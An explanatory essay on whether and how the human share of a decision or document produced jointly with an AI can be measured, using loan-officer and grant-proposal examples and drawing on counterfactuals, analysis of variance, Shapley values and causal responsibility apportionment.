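# Measuring how much of an outcome a human determined when a person and an AI produce it together

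## What could it mean that a person determined part of a result?

People now make many decisions and write many documents together with AI systems. A bank's software scores a borrower before an employee decides on the loan. A scientist drafts a paper with a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes in response to a typed instruction, or prompt. Regulators who require a human decision, funders who pay for original ideas, and courts that have to identify an author often want to know how much of the result the person determined. Researchers in several fields have proposed ways to answer this, and some of them yield a percentage. This percentage can be called the decision share, meaning the fraction of what determined an outcome that came from the human. Whether such a fraction exists is an open question, partly because people who ask for it are often asking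 for different things.

One example is a loan officer who decides after seeing an AI's recommendation. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement at a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China. An AI system there examines each application using more than 20,000 variables and recommends approval or denial, along with an amount, interest rate and term. An officer reads the recommendation, spends about half an hour in an online meeting with the applicant and the colleague who took the application, and then makes the final decision.

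In the other case, an applicant writes a grant proposal with an AI. The applicant starts with a rough idea, asks a language model for ways to frame it, picks one, has the model write a draft, rewrites some parts and submits the proposal under their own name. Funders have begun to make rules about this. NIH (2025), the main US funder of medical research, announced that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicants' original ideas. The notice gives no threshold for "substantially".

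Someone who asks how much of the loan decision or the proposal was the human's may want to know any of six things.

| Share of what? | The loan officer | The grant applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Time spent on the file, next to the work the software did | Hours of drafting and correcting |
| Words | Who wrote the reasons in the decision report | Who composed the sentences |
| Information | Facts from the meeting that the AI lacked | Unpublished results and field knowledge that went into the prompts |
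| Choices | Who picked the amount, rate and term | Who picked the research question and the framing |
| Causal effect | Whether the loan would have gone out without the officer | Whether the proposal would have come out differently, or won money, without the applicant |
| Responsibility | Who answers for an unlawful refusal | Who answers for an invented citation |

Different ways of measuring a person's contribution can give very different results for the same piece of work. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, imagine one student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from the AI, and another who dictates every goal and constraint over a hundred turns and uses the AI as a typist. The first student did everything and the second almost nothing if we count words, but nearly the reverse is true if we count choices.

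Funders' rules already differ along these lines. The rule at NLnet (2026), a foundation that pays for open internet technology, is mostly about words. NLnet used to accept documented AI use in proposals and now bars generative AI from writing them, except to support accessibility needs. The European Research Council's guidelines for its reviewers, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), are mostly about choices. A reviewer may let a secure local tool expand bullet points into full paragraphs if the text adds no new judgements, but may not ask any AI to assess a proposal's merit. A reviewer could therefore comply after writing few of the report's sentences, though the council would rather have the bullet points. NIH mixes the two, because its rule concerns who came up with the ideas but it plans to enforce the rule with software that detects AI-generated text.

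How well AI's share of the text indicates its share of the ideas is partly an empirical question. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the fraction of AI-modified sentences in the abstracts of US grant proposals and awards. Abstracts from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, one near zero and one around 10–15%. This fraction alone doesn't show who thought of the study. But the same investigators' projects were more similar to recently funded work when the fraction was higher, and having a model reword abstracts from 2021 barely changed this similarity. This suggests that something about the ideas changes along with the wording. The finding is a correlation, though, and investigators may use AI more when they have a more conventional project to write up.

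The lender's figures show a different mismatch, between the officers' influence on decisions and their effect on profit. The AI had recommended denying 61% of the loans that officers approved, so the officers seem very influential in the decisions. (This is not the rate at which they overruled the AI, because it excludes the applications they refused.) Compared with following the AI's terms, their average effect on profit was about minus 0.5% of the money lent. That is a valid causal effect, but it is hard to express a negative contribution as a share of the profit.

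### Counterfactuals, baselines and interactions

Causal effect needs the most apparatus. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different: had the officer learned nothing in the meeting, the bank would have refused the loan. Nobody can observe that refusal, so one has to work it out from a model of how the decision came about. The usual tool is a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable is produced from others. A toy version for the loan officer needs two:

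- A = 1 if the credit score is at least 600, otherwise 0
- D = 1 if A = 1 or G = 1, otherwise 0

Here A is the AI's recommendation and D the officer's decision, with 1 for approval. G is 1 if the officer learns in the meeting that a relative will guarantee the loan. For an applicant with a score of 550 and a guarantor, A = 0, G = 1 and D = 1. To compute the counterfactual, we keep the score at 550, set G to 0 and run the equations again. A stays at 0 and D drops to 0. What the officer learned was pivotal because changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the outcome. If the same applicant had a score of 650, the AI would recommend approval and the officer would approve. Setting G to 0 would then leave D at 1, so what the officer learned in the meeting would make no difference.

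Anyone who applies the method to a real officer has to estimate or assume the equations, and the accuracy of the answer depends on those estimates or assumptions.

Setting G to 0 also requires choosing a baseline, which is whatever replaces the person's actual input. Suppose an officer working with the AI judges 88 of 100 applications correctly. The AI alone would have judged 80 correctly, the officer alone 75, and an average officer with the same AI 86. The officer then added 8 correct decisions compared with the AI alone, but only 2 compared with an average colleague. The AI added 13 compared with the officer alone. Each figure is correct for its baseline. Chen and colleagues use the AI alone as their baseline. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) instead uses a human-only policy. In its framework, introducing a joint system is blameworthy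 to the extent that it makes wrong decisions more probable than they would be under that policy. With the figures above, the blame would be zero, since errors fall from 25 to 12.

An interaction is the difference between the joint effect of several causes and the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a proposal with a dull idea in plain prose has a 10% chance of funding. A good idea in plain prose has a 20% chance, a dull idea with AI polish 12%, and a good idea with AI polish 30%. The good idea alone adds 10 percentage points and the polish alone adds 2, but together they add 20, and it isn't obvious who should get credit for the other 8. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, divides this surplus by averaging what each contributor adds over all the orders in which they could have joined, but there are formal arguments that no division of an interaction is the true one.

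Finally, a measure can be prospective, estimating the influence a person is expected to have, or retrospective, assessing the influence they had on a past event. An officer who overrules the AI on one file in fifty has little expected influence on the next file, but determines the result for the file where they overrule it. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) built a prospective measure to help designers compare systems before anything goes wrong. It uses entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) explain that this measure cannot be applied to a single past event, because entropy is calculated from the whole distribution of a variable and one event shows only one value. Inquiries, however, are usually about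 single events. Douer and Meyer give the example of the Swiss bank UBS, which lost over $2 billion to unauthorised trading in 2011 after failing to act on a warning from its own risk systems. How often such warnings had been false alarms matters for judging whether it was reasonable to ignore this one, but it does not show what acting on it would have changed.

### Causal and role responsibility

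The resignation at UBS relates to the last row of the table, where two ideas are often confused. Douer and Meyer distinguish role responsibility, the duties that an organisation assigns to a person and that the person must answer for, from causal responsibility, what the person actually contributed to the outcome. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) describes a loan-approval scheme that gives the officer a great deal of role responsibility, because the officer holds final authority, may override any recommendation and can pause the system if it shows bias. These powers do not establish how often the officer's review will change who gets a loan.

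Douer and Meyer give several reasons why a person can be held responsible for a result without having determined much of it. An organisation may give someone a duty without the authority to carry it out. A person may have the authority but face a system too opaque to supervise. A person can also have full authority and full control and still hardly affect the outcomes, because the machine is usually right and the person, sensibly, usually goes along with it. In a weapon system that Douer and Meyer modelled, the operator made the final decision on every target. By their measure, the operator's share of the outcome was still below 10% when the machine was three times as sensitive as the operator in telling targets from non-targets and both used the same weighting of possible errors.

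Something can also influence a result without being expected to answer for it. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, the blogger benjosaur, who builds AI tools in government, discusses software that sorts public responses to a proposed law into themes. The choice of themes narrows which policies will later look reasonable, so the software influences the final decision, but no one expects it to answer for the law.

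People do not assign blame solely according to causal contribution. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 participants to imagine assessing loans with either a person or an AI, then learning that the team had discriminated against applicants. Participants rated their own responsibility at an average of 48 out of 100 with an AI teammate and 41 with a human one. Three further studies found gaps of 9 to 14 points. Both kinds of team had identical tasks, so the human's causal contribution does not explain the difference. The researchers attribute it to a belief that an AI has less autonomy and that the human must therefore have had the discretion. The scenarios were imagined, and the size of the gap may not carry over to a real bank, but its direction still makes it harder to infer a person's causal share from how much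 blame people assign them.

Knowing how much of a result a person caused also doesn't settle who should answer for it. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that a criticism written by an AI can be acceptable in a peer review if the reviewer has checked it, agrees with it and can defend it. By the same reasoning, whether a grant applicant can fully answer for a section depends on whether they meet those conditions, not on whether they or a model drafted it.

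### Why the parts are hard to separate

In work done with an AI, a reader can seldom remove one party's contribution and look at what is left, as they could if two people had each written half of a proposal. For example, an applicant's prompt may shape a draft that contains an aim the applicant had not considered. Once the applicant restates that aim in the next prompt, it looks like their own. Kim and colleagues call this indirect influence, where one party's action supplies the context in which the other formulates a new requirement. The user can also influence the AI this way, as when a vague wish leads it to propose something specific.

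Human co-authors influence each other too, but one can ask each of them afterwards what they had in mind. In *Nobody Did This*, a workshop proposal, Imteyaz, Rifat and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that in much AI-assisted work the boundary between the two contributions "was never established during the process itself", so no record could recover it. In one proposed exercise, groups receive a report, its drafts and a complete log of AI use, and try to work out who came up with the central framing. The organisers predict that the log will not settle this, which is plausible but not yet shown. They accept that the contributions stay separable in simpler uses, such as a grammar check.

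The loan officer has the same problem in a milder form. A recommendation to deny gives the officer something to ask about in the meeting. Without the AI, the officer wouldn't ask those questions, so what the officer would have added alone differs from what the officer added with the AI. The officer's contribution also depends on instructions and incentives. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment in which loan officers decided more accurately and more fairly when the researcher encouraged them to evaluate AI recommendations critically. At the Zhejiang lender, management began in July 2024 to count default rates explicitly in officers' evaluations. Chen and colleagues found that, after the change, what officers learned from borrowers did more for profit, while complex files and fatigue did more harm. Any figure for the officer's contribution therefore reflects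 the AI, the instructions and the incentives as much as the officer.

### What a good measure would have to do

A measure should at least track influence, rising when the person's input made more of a difference and not when the person was merely present. This rules out some convenient measures, such as how often the person agrees with the AI. An officer who agrees with it on 95% of files may have reached the same verdicts independently, or may have clicked "accept" without reading. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) therefore develops metrics of AI influence that go beyond agreement rates.

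The measure also needs a stated baseline, since the officer in the example above could truthfully report a contribution of 8 or 2 depending on the baseline. Ideally, users would try more than one. Chen and colleagues did something like this for loans the AI recommended denying. They first calculated the profit from following the AI using the interest rate it had suggested. They then recalculated it using the average rate officers had charged the month before, reasoning that the money would have gone to other borrowers, and their conclusions held.

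Two analysts with the same record should arrive at roughly the same figure, and so should one analyst who repeats the measurement. Douer and Meyer point out that expert witnesses who divide responsibility in court can reach different conclusions depending on their statistical method, which confuses judges and juries. Repeatability is not enough, though, because a word count is repeatable whether or not the words were what mattered.

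The hardest requirement may be that the measure stay accurate once people use it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) applies this to grant proposals. AI makes polish easier to produce, so polish is weaker evidence of competence, yet evaluators go on rewarding it. Publishing the human share of a result would invite people to game it. An applicant could retype the model's paragraphs by hand, and Ye notes that workers who lose credit when a log shows AI help have reason to switch to private tools that leave no log. A loan officer could change a loan's term by a month to show some independent judgement. Targets already seem to affect decisions at the Zhejiang lender, where officers' choices did worse against the AI's late on Fridays, when weekly targets were coming due. If a bank scored its officers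 on how much they added to the AI's advice, it would have to expect them to override that advice sometimes just to raise their scores.

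## Can credit for a joint result be divided between two causes?

To publish the human share of a result, a bank or a funder would need a rule for dividing credit between the person and the AI. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about a similar division, between genes and environment, and many of them think that a single outcome, such as one woman's height, can't be divided this way. Economists have a rule that gives each participant in any joint venture a share of the proceeds. The rule's arithmetic is sound, so the disagreement is over what the shares mean.

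### Forces and genes

*Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 2010, first published in 1988) begins with a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. We can use classical physics to work out which of them contributed more. Newton's law gives the force due to mass and Coulomb's law gives the force due to electric charge, each without reference to the other. The forces add, so if gravity alone would accelerate the particle by 3 metres per second squared and electricity alone by 2 in the same direction, together they accelerate it by 5. Switching gravity off would reduce the acceleration by 3, which is also what gravity produces by itself. So "How much did gravity contribute?" and "How much difference did gravity make?" have the same answer.

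Sober's contrasting case is Jane, whose height depends on her genes and her environment. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that Jane grew to 170 cm on a good diet and would have reached 150 cm on a poor one. With different genes, she would have reached 160 cm on the good diet and 148 cm on the poor one. Her genes then make a difference of 10 cm on the good diet and 2 cm on the poor one. There is no figure for what her genes would do by themselves, because a person can't grow without food or oxygen. So the question of how much of Jane's height her genes contributed has no answer.

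We can still ask whether genes or diet made more difference, but the answer depends on which alternatives we compare with Jane's actual genes and diet. Her good diet made her 20 cm taller than the poor diet would have, which is a bigger difference than her genes made. If we instead compare her diet with a slightly worse one, on which she would have reached 165 cm, it made a difference of only 5 cm, less than her genes did.

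People who ask for a decision share usually want to know how much the human contributed, and work done with an AI tends to resemble Jane's case more than the particle's. The earlier grant proposal example illustrates the problem, here with invented success rates. The applicant's department keeps a stock proposal on file. The department can submit it unchanged, the applicant can rework it without AI, a colleague can paste it into a language model and submit the output as is, or the applicant and the model can work on it together.

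| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Without the applicant | 10% | 30% |
| With the applicant | 20% | 80% |

The applicant alone adds 10 percentage points to the stock proposal's chances, and the AI alone adds 20. Together they add 70, raising the chances from 10% to 80%. If the separate effects added up, the gain would be 30 points, and crediting the applicant with 10 of them would be natural. The other 40 points appear only when both take part, and anyone calculating a decision share has to assign them to someone.

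### Shares of variation

Lewontin (2006, first published in 1974) makes the same point about single results in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, using bricklaying as an example. If two men lay bricks, we can fairly measure what each did by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

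Geneticists got around this by asking about a population instead of a person. Analysis of variance splits the variance in a population's heights (their average squared distance from the mean) into a part associated with differences in genes, a part associated with differences in environment, and a part due to the interaction between genes and environment. One could do the same for co-written proposals. Lewontin objected that the split depends on who is in the population.

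The four rates above can illustrate this. Suppose half of all proposals include the applicant's own work, and proposals with and without it are equally likely to use AI. The variation in the chance of success then splits as follows.

| Source of variation | Half of proposals use AI | 90% of proposals use AI |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's work | 31% | 75% |
| AI use | 55% | 20% |
| Interaction | 14% | 5% |

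The human's share more than doubles, although applicants and AI are as capable as before. When almost everyone uses AI, its use hardly varies, so it can't account for much of the variation in results. A funder would be wrong to conclude from AI's 20% share that it matters little, because taking AI away from an applicant would still cut their chances from 80% to 20%.

Lewontin adds that removing a source of variation can make total variation larger. If only one proposal in ten uses AI, the chances of success have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 15 points. If the funder gave everyone the AI, AI use would no longer vary, but the standard deviation would rise to 25 points, because the applicant's own work makes much more difference when it is combined with AI.

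Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of the two causes simply add. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the level of the other, and the analysis can recover that difference from any population. People often assume that effects add because this is the simplest hypothesis, which Lewontin calls a prejudice. They also assume it when the interaction looks small in their data, but Lewontin points out that data from a narrow range of conditions will usually understate the interaction.

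Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, accepts that such figures don't carry over from one population to another but denies that this makes them useless. Many causal claims in the less exact sciences have the same limitation, and Bourrat argues that rejecting heritability for this reason would mean rejecting most of them too. It is better to state the population along with the claim. That seems right, and it applies equally to measures of human involvement based on entropy, which Bourrat treats as the counterpart of variance for categories. A bank could report that officers accounted for some percentage of the variation in loan decisions last year, among those applicants and with that AI, but a bank with different customers could not use the same figure.

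### Strength against a chosen alternative

Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees with Lewontin about variance but rejects a conclusion that Sober drew, that different sciences must apportion responsibility in different ways. Northcott offers one formula for physics and biology alike:

strength of cause C = E(C₁ and W) − E(C₀ and W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the cause as it actually was, C₀ is the alternative to it, and W is the background conditions, which are the same in both terms. Physics seemed to need no alternative only because everyone assumes it is zero. The Earth's gravity has a larger effect on a particle when the alternative is no gravity than when the alternative is the Moon's gravity.

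The formula also covers an example in which Sober saw two ideas of causal importance. Holmes shoots Moriarty dead, but Watson also had a revolver and would have fired if Holmes hadn't. Holmes's shot seems all-important, yet it also seems to have made no difference. Northcott answers that we are comparing the shot with two alternatives. Its strength is 1 compared with neither man firing, because Moriarty would have lived, and 0 compared with Watson firing, because Moriarty would have died anyway.

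Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, shows why the alternative matters in practice with the example of a farmer who can afford either better fertiliser or a better breed of plant. An analysis of variance on the farmer's present crop attributes far more of the variation in height to fertiliser than to breed. If the fertiliser on offer would add 7.5 units of average height and the new breed 2.5, fertiliser is the better purchase. But if the fertiliser would add 3 units and the breed 5, the farmer should buy the new breed, even though the analysis of variance still ranks fertiliser higher.

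Northcott also disputes the view that a single result can't be apportioned between interacting causes. Suppose a plant with the best fertiliser and the most expensive genes is 145 cm tall. For that plant, the fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm compared with the average of the other fertilisers, and the genes made a difference of 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other strains. But Northcott denies that any one apportionment is canonical, since other alternatives would give other figures. If the alternatives are no genes at all and no environment at all, genes and environment each have a strength of 145 cm.

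This is a good answer to Sober, but it doesn't produce a decision share. The two strengths of 145 cm add up to twice the plant's height. Northcott sees no paradox in this, because the joint strength of genes and environment is also 145 cm and the separate strengths don't have to add up to it. The same thing happens with the proposal. The applicant adds 50 points compared with the AI working alone (80 minus 30), and the AI adds 60 compared with the applicant working alone (80 minus 20). Each figure helps someone decide whether to drop the applicant or the AI, but they total 110 points, more than the whole gain of 70, so they can't both be shares of it.

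### The Shapley value

Economists met this problem when they asked how partners should divide what they earn together. In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham consider a group that produces 1 when everybody takes part and 0 when anybody is missing. Each member's marginal contribution is then 1, but the group has only 1 to divide, so it needs some system of weights. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed one in the early 1950s.

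Write v(S) for the result that a group S would achieve. The Shapley value of contributor i is the improvement that i brings on joining, averaged over every possible order of joining:

φᵢ = sum over all groups S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of contributors and |S| is the number already in the group S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two contributors there are only two orders, so each fraction is one half. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the result as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

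For the proposal, the calculation looks like this.

| Order | Human adds | AI adds | Human's share of the 70 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human first, AI last | 10 (from 10% to 20%) | 60 (from 20% to 80%) | 14% |
| AI first, human last | 50 (from 30% to 80%) | 20 (from 10% to 30%) | 71% |
| Average (Shapley value) | 30 | 40 | 43% |

The argument for using this average instead of either row above it rests on four axioms, conditions one might expect a fair division to meet.

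- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole gain. *SAVOIR* (2026), which uses the rule to credit single utterances in a conversation, writes this gain as the result with everyone minus the result with no one. That is why we divide 70 points here and not 80.
- Symmetry: two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get equal credit.
- Null player: a contributor who never changes the result gets nothing.
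- Additivity: if we work out the credits for two competitions separately and add them, we get the same credits as if we had treated the two competitions as one.

Shapley proved that only one rule meets all of these. (His original list, set out in Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, had three axioms because his version of efficiency also covered contributors who add nothing.) The proposal illustrates the proof for two contributors. Its gain consists of 10 points that the human achieves with or without the AI, 20 that the AI achieves with or without the human, and 40 that require both. The AI is a null player in the 10-point part, so by efficiency the human gets all 10. Likewise, the AI gets all of the 20-point part. Neither can achieve any of the 40-point part alone, so symmetry gives them 20 each. By additivity, we can add these shares, which gives the human 30 points and the AI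 40.

The proof also shows where the 43% comes from. The rates determine who gets credit for 30 of the 70 points. The symmetry axiom splits the other 40 equally, and no further data about this proposal or similar ones could show that an equal split is correct. Symmetry is reasonable for two business partners who have agreed to be treated as equals, but it is less clear why a funder should apply it to an applicant and an AI.

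A funder could instead share the 40 points in proportion to what each contributor can do alone, a ratio of 10 to 20. The human would then have 23 points, or 33% of the gain. This rule also divides the whole gain, gives equal contributors equal shares, and gives nothing to a contributor who never adds anything. It violates additivity, but additivity is a bookkeeping convenience with no obvious bearing on who deserves credit for a proposal.

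Researchers who use the Shapley value to credit AI models are sometimes more confident than this. *Compositional RL* (2026), a paper on training language models to work in groups, uses the value to define a model's strength as a collaborator, on the grounds that no other value satisfies the axioms. That makes sense for a developer, who wants to know how useful a model will be on average across the different groups it may join. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, likewise calls it an a priori evaluation of a player's prospects. But an applicant who has just won a grant worked in only one group. Half of the weight in that applicant's 43% comes from comparing working alone with not working at all, neither of which happened.

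Some tests of these methods also avoid the difficult case, in which the causes interact. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) checks a new method against the Shapley value on a medical workflow in which three AI agents solve separate subproblems and their answers are combined without any interaction. This is a sensible first check of the mathematics, but without interaction each agent adds the same amount regardless of the order in which the agents are added, so every reasonable rule divides the credit the same way.

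### Credit for a result that has already happened

Prospective and retrospective credit can differ greatly. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which job training raised incomes on average, but most people who trained and then earned a lot would have done so without the training. Similarly, an AI could raise the average applicant's chances but have little to do with the success of the people who win.

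Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, offer a way to divide responsibility for a past event. Their example is a worker who smoked, worked with asbestos and now has lung cancer. In data from a Norwegian county, the rate of lung cancer was 0.12% for people with neither exposure, 0.95% for smoking alone, 0.67% for asbestos alone and 4.51% for both. Under the paper's assumptions, the probability that the worker would have escaped cancer is about 85% without smoking and 79% without asbestos. These probabilities add up to 164%, so they cannot serve as shares of responsibility.

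Luo and colleagues instead suppose that each person belongs to a hidden causal type, which determines whether that person would get cancer under each of the four combinations of smoking and asbestos exposure. Some workers get cancer only with both exposures. Some get it whenever they smoke, some whenever they work with asbestos, and some if they do either. A few would get it regardless, and others never would. Nobody can observe a worker's type, because each worker experiences only one combination. But one can still decide how to divide responsibility within each type and then average over the types the worker might belong to.

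The method makes four assumptions. First, neither exposure affects the other. Second, there is no confounding, so people with different exposures don't also differ in some unmeasured way that affects their risk. Third, neither exposure protects anybody. This condition, called monotonicity, reduces the sixteen possible types to the six listed above. Fourth, responsibility within a type follows what Luo and colleagues call the active-only rule, under which the only active cause gets 100% of the responsibility, two active causes get 50% each, and an inactive cause gets none.

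Write r₀₀ for the rate with neither cause, r₁₀ for the first cause alone, r₀₁ for the second alone and r₁₁ for both. Then:

- responsibility of the first cause = (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁
- responsibility of the second cause = (r₁₁ + r₀₁ − r₁₀ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁
- background = r₀₀ / r₁₁

For the worker, smoking bears 51.77% of the responsibility, asbestos 45.57%, and the remaining 2.66% goes to background factors such as genetic susceptibility.

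The same formula works for credit. Here the human is the first cause, the AI is the second, and winning the grant is the outcome. The human's share is (80 + 20 − 30 − 10) / 160, or 37.5%. The AI's is (80 + 30 − 20 − 10) / 160, or 50%. The remaining 12.5% goes to the background, because the stock proposal would have won 10 times in 100, so one in eight of the winning proposals would have won anyway.

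The formula needs only the four rates, even though they don't determine how many proposals belong to each type. For 100 proposals, both columns of counts in this table fit the rates, as do any counts in between.

| The proposal wins... | Credit to human / AI | One possible mix | Another possible mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| only with both | 50% / 50% | 40 | 50 |
| whenever the human takes part | 100% / 0% | 10 | 0 |
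| whenever the AI takes part | 0% / 100% | 20 | 10 |
| if either takes part | 50% / 50% | 0 | 10 |
| regardless | 0% / 0% | 10 | 10 |
| never | excluded | 20 | 20 |

With the numbers on the left, the human gets full credit for 10 proposals and half credit for 40, which makes 30. With the numbers on the right, the human gets half credit for 50 and for another 10, which also makes 30. To keep the rates the same, each proposal taken from the human's row must be matched by one taken from the AI's row, and the two become one proposal that needs both and one that either is enough for. The human loses one full credit and gains two halves, so the human's share is 30 of the 80 winning proposals, or 37.5%, whatever the unknown mix is.

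The 30 is no coincidence. Move the 2 in the denominator up into the numerator and rearrange:

(r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2 = ½(r₁₀ − r₀₀) + ½(r₁₁ − r₀₁)

The right side is the average of what the human adds when joining first and when joining last, which is the Shapley value, here 30 points. The two methods differ only in what they divide this value by. The Shapley share divides it by the gain of 70 points and gets 43%. Luo and colleagues divide it by all 80 wins, including those that would have happened anyway, and get 37.5%.

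Two different approaches arrive at the Shapley value, but their agreement is weaker support for it than it seems, because both split the joint part equally. The hidden types do explain what the percentage means. Under the active-only rule, the human's credit for any one winning proposal is 0%, 50% or 100%, and 37.5% is the average over proposals that we cannot tell apart. For an applicant's own grant, the figure therefore combines the probability that the grant belonged to each type with the convention of splitting credit equally where both the human and the AI mattered.

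### How much depends on the convention

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a convention and try three others on the cancer data. Assigning more responsibility to background vulnerability lowers smoking's share from 52% to 33%. Treating asbestos exposure at work as more blameworthy gives smoking 40–41%, and treating smoking as more blameworthy gives it 61–62%. The last two results are ranges because the unknown mix of types no longer cancels out. Which rule to use depends on the case and its legal setting, and the paper does not fully analyze that choice.

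The choice of rule matters so much here because at least two-thirds of cancers in workers with both exposures required both. It matters less in a dataset Luo and colleagues made up, where asbestos alone gives a risk of 4%, close to the 4.51% for both. All four rules then assign more responsibility to asbestos than to smoking, even the one designed to count against smokers. So a claim about which of two causes was larger can sometimes hold under any reasonable rule, and a funder could check whether it does.

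The invented proposal fails that check because the same four success rates produce different shares depending on how a funder divides the credit when both the human and the AI were active. If the funder gives the human three-quarters of that credit, reasoning that only the human had an idea to express, the human's share rises to between 50% and 56%. If the funder gives the AI three-quarters because it did most of the drafting, the human's share drops to between 19% and 25%.

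Courts and businesses use cruder rules, which can assign a whole result to one cause. Luo and colleagues describe a 2011 case in which a claimant had breathed asbestos both at work and from the general environment. Exposure at work had raised the risk by only about 18%, well below the doubling that courts often look for, but the UK Supreme Court assigned full responsibility to the workplace exposure. In online advertising, a common rule gives all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. A funder would be applying much the same rule if it credited a proposal to whoever made the final edit.

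The other assumptions are also harder to accept for people and AI than for smoking and asbestos. Monotonicity means that adding the AI never causes a proposal to fail that would have won without it. But an AI may flatten an original idea, and under a rule like NIH's a proposal could fail because it reads as machine-written. People don't always help either. The officers' choices at the Zhejiang lender slightly reduced average profit. Monotonicity can fail even when the success rates are in the expected order. If the AI made 5 proposals in 100 fail and 65 others succeed, the overall rate would still rise from 20% to 80%. Luo and colleagues say their results no longer apply directly once monotonicity is weakened.

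Comparisons of success rates can be confounded because applicants choose whether to use AI. If they use it mostly for conventional projects, and reviewers favor such projects, the comparison will attribute the effect of project choice to AI. Random assignment would solve this, but few applicants would let a researcher randomly decide whether they use AI on a proposal that their salary depends on.

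### When the human has read the AI's draft

The assumption that neither cause affects the other fails here because an AI's draft influences what the applicant writes next, whereas smoking does not make anyone work with asbestos. Advertisers have a similar problem, because people who have seen a display ad respond more strongly to a later search ad.

Lewontin describes what can go wrong when one cause acts through another. Suppose a gene affects skin colour, employers discriminate by skin colour, and people with the gene earn less as a result. An analysis of variance would classify economic success as heritable. That is correct in one sense, since the gene does start the causal chain, but it leaves out the employers' role. Similarly, if an AI's draft prompts the applicant to think of a better experiment, someone has to decide whether to count the experiment as the AI's effect or the applicant's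 work.

This decision can greatly change the human's share. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the proposal would succeed 50% of the time if the applicant wrote their part without seeing the AI's draft and a colleague merged the two, and 80% of the time if the applicant read the draft first. Of the 70-point gain, 40 points don't depend on reading the draft, and the Shapley value gives 15 of these to the human (the average of 10 and 20) and 25 to the AI. The other 30 points come from the applicant's response to the draft. If they count as the human's work, the human has 45 of the 70 points, or 64%. If they count as an effect of the AI, the human has 15, or 21%. The original calculation implicitly split them equally, which gives the human 43%.

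We could credit the applicant, who noticed what was wrong with the draft and thought of something better, which is what we usually praise an author for. We could also credit the AI, because a different draft would have led to a different experiment, and the applicant might never have thought of this one alone. We can't use the success rates to choose between these views, because on both views the AI affected the applicant and the applicant affected the proposal.

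Reading the draft also means that the two contributors join in a real order. The Shapley value averages over all possible orders because, in the abstract, there is no reason to favor one. At the Zhejiang lender the AI always goes first, so putting the officer first describes a different workflow, with its own success rate. Counting only the actual order would give the whole joint effect to whoever goes last, and it wouldn't resolve the grant proposal, where the applicant and the AI take turns and each goes both before and after the other.

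### What "neither" and "alone" would mean in practice

The calculations so far took the four success rates as given. For a real proposal, only one of the four situations occurred, so someone has to assume what would have happened in the other three. Those assumptions can change the answer as much as the choice of rule can.

The "neither" case is the strangest, because taken literally it means no applicant and no AI, so no proposal and no grant. The 10% in the example came from a stock proposal that someone in the department had written earlier. "AI alone" has a similar problem, because a language model can't write a proposal without a prompt. In the example, a colleague supplied the prompt and pressed send, so that cell included human work that the calculation credited to no one.

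If we take absence literally, nobody prompts the AI when the applicant is absent, so the success rate is 0% both for the AI alone and for neither. The applicant still succeeds 20% of the time alone and 80% with the AI. The applicant's Shapley value is then 50 points (the average of 20 and 80) out of a gain of 80, or 62.5%, compared with 43% with the stock proposal and a helpful colleague. If the applicant also cannot write at all without the AI, each is essential and the applicant's share is 50%, whatever the quality of the ideas or the prose. In Northcott's plant example, genes and environment got equal credit in the same way, by comparison with having none of either.

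"Human alone" could mean the applicant working the same number of hours as before, or as many as it takes to finish. It might allow a spellchecker, a search engine, or advice from a colleague the applicant would have asked if there had been no AI. It could also mean an applicant who has never used AI, or one who has just lost access after relying on it for two years. The second may write worse proposals than the first, so using the second as the baseline would give the AI more credit because it had made the applicant dependent on it.

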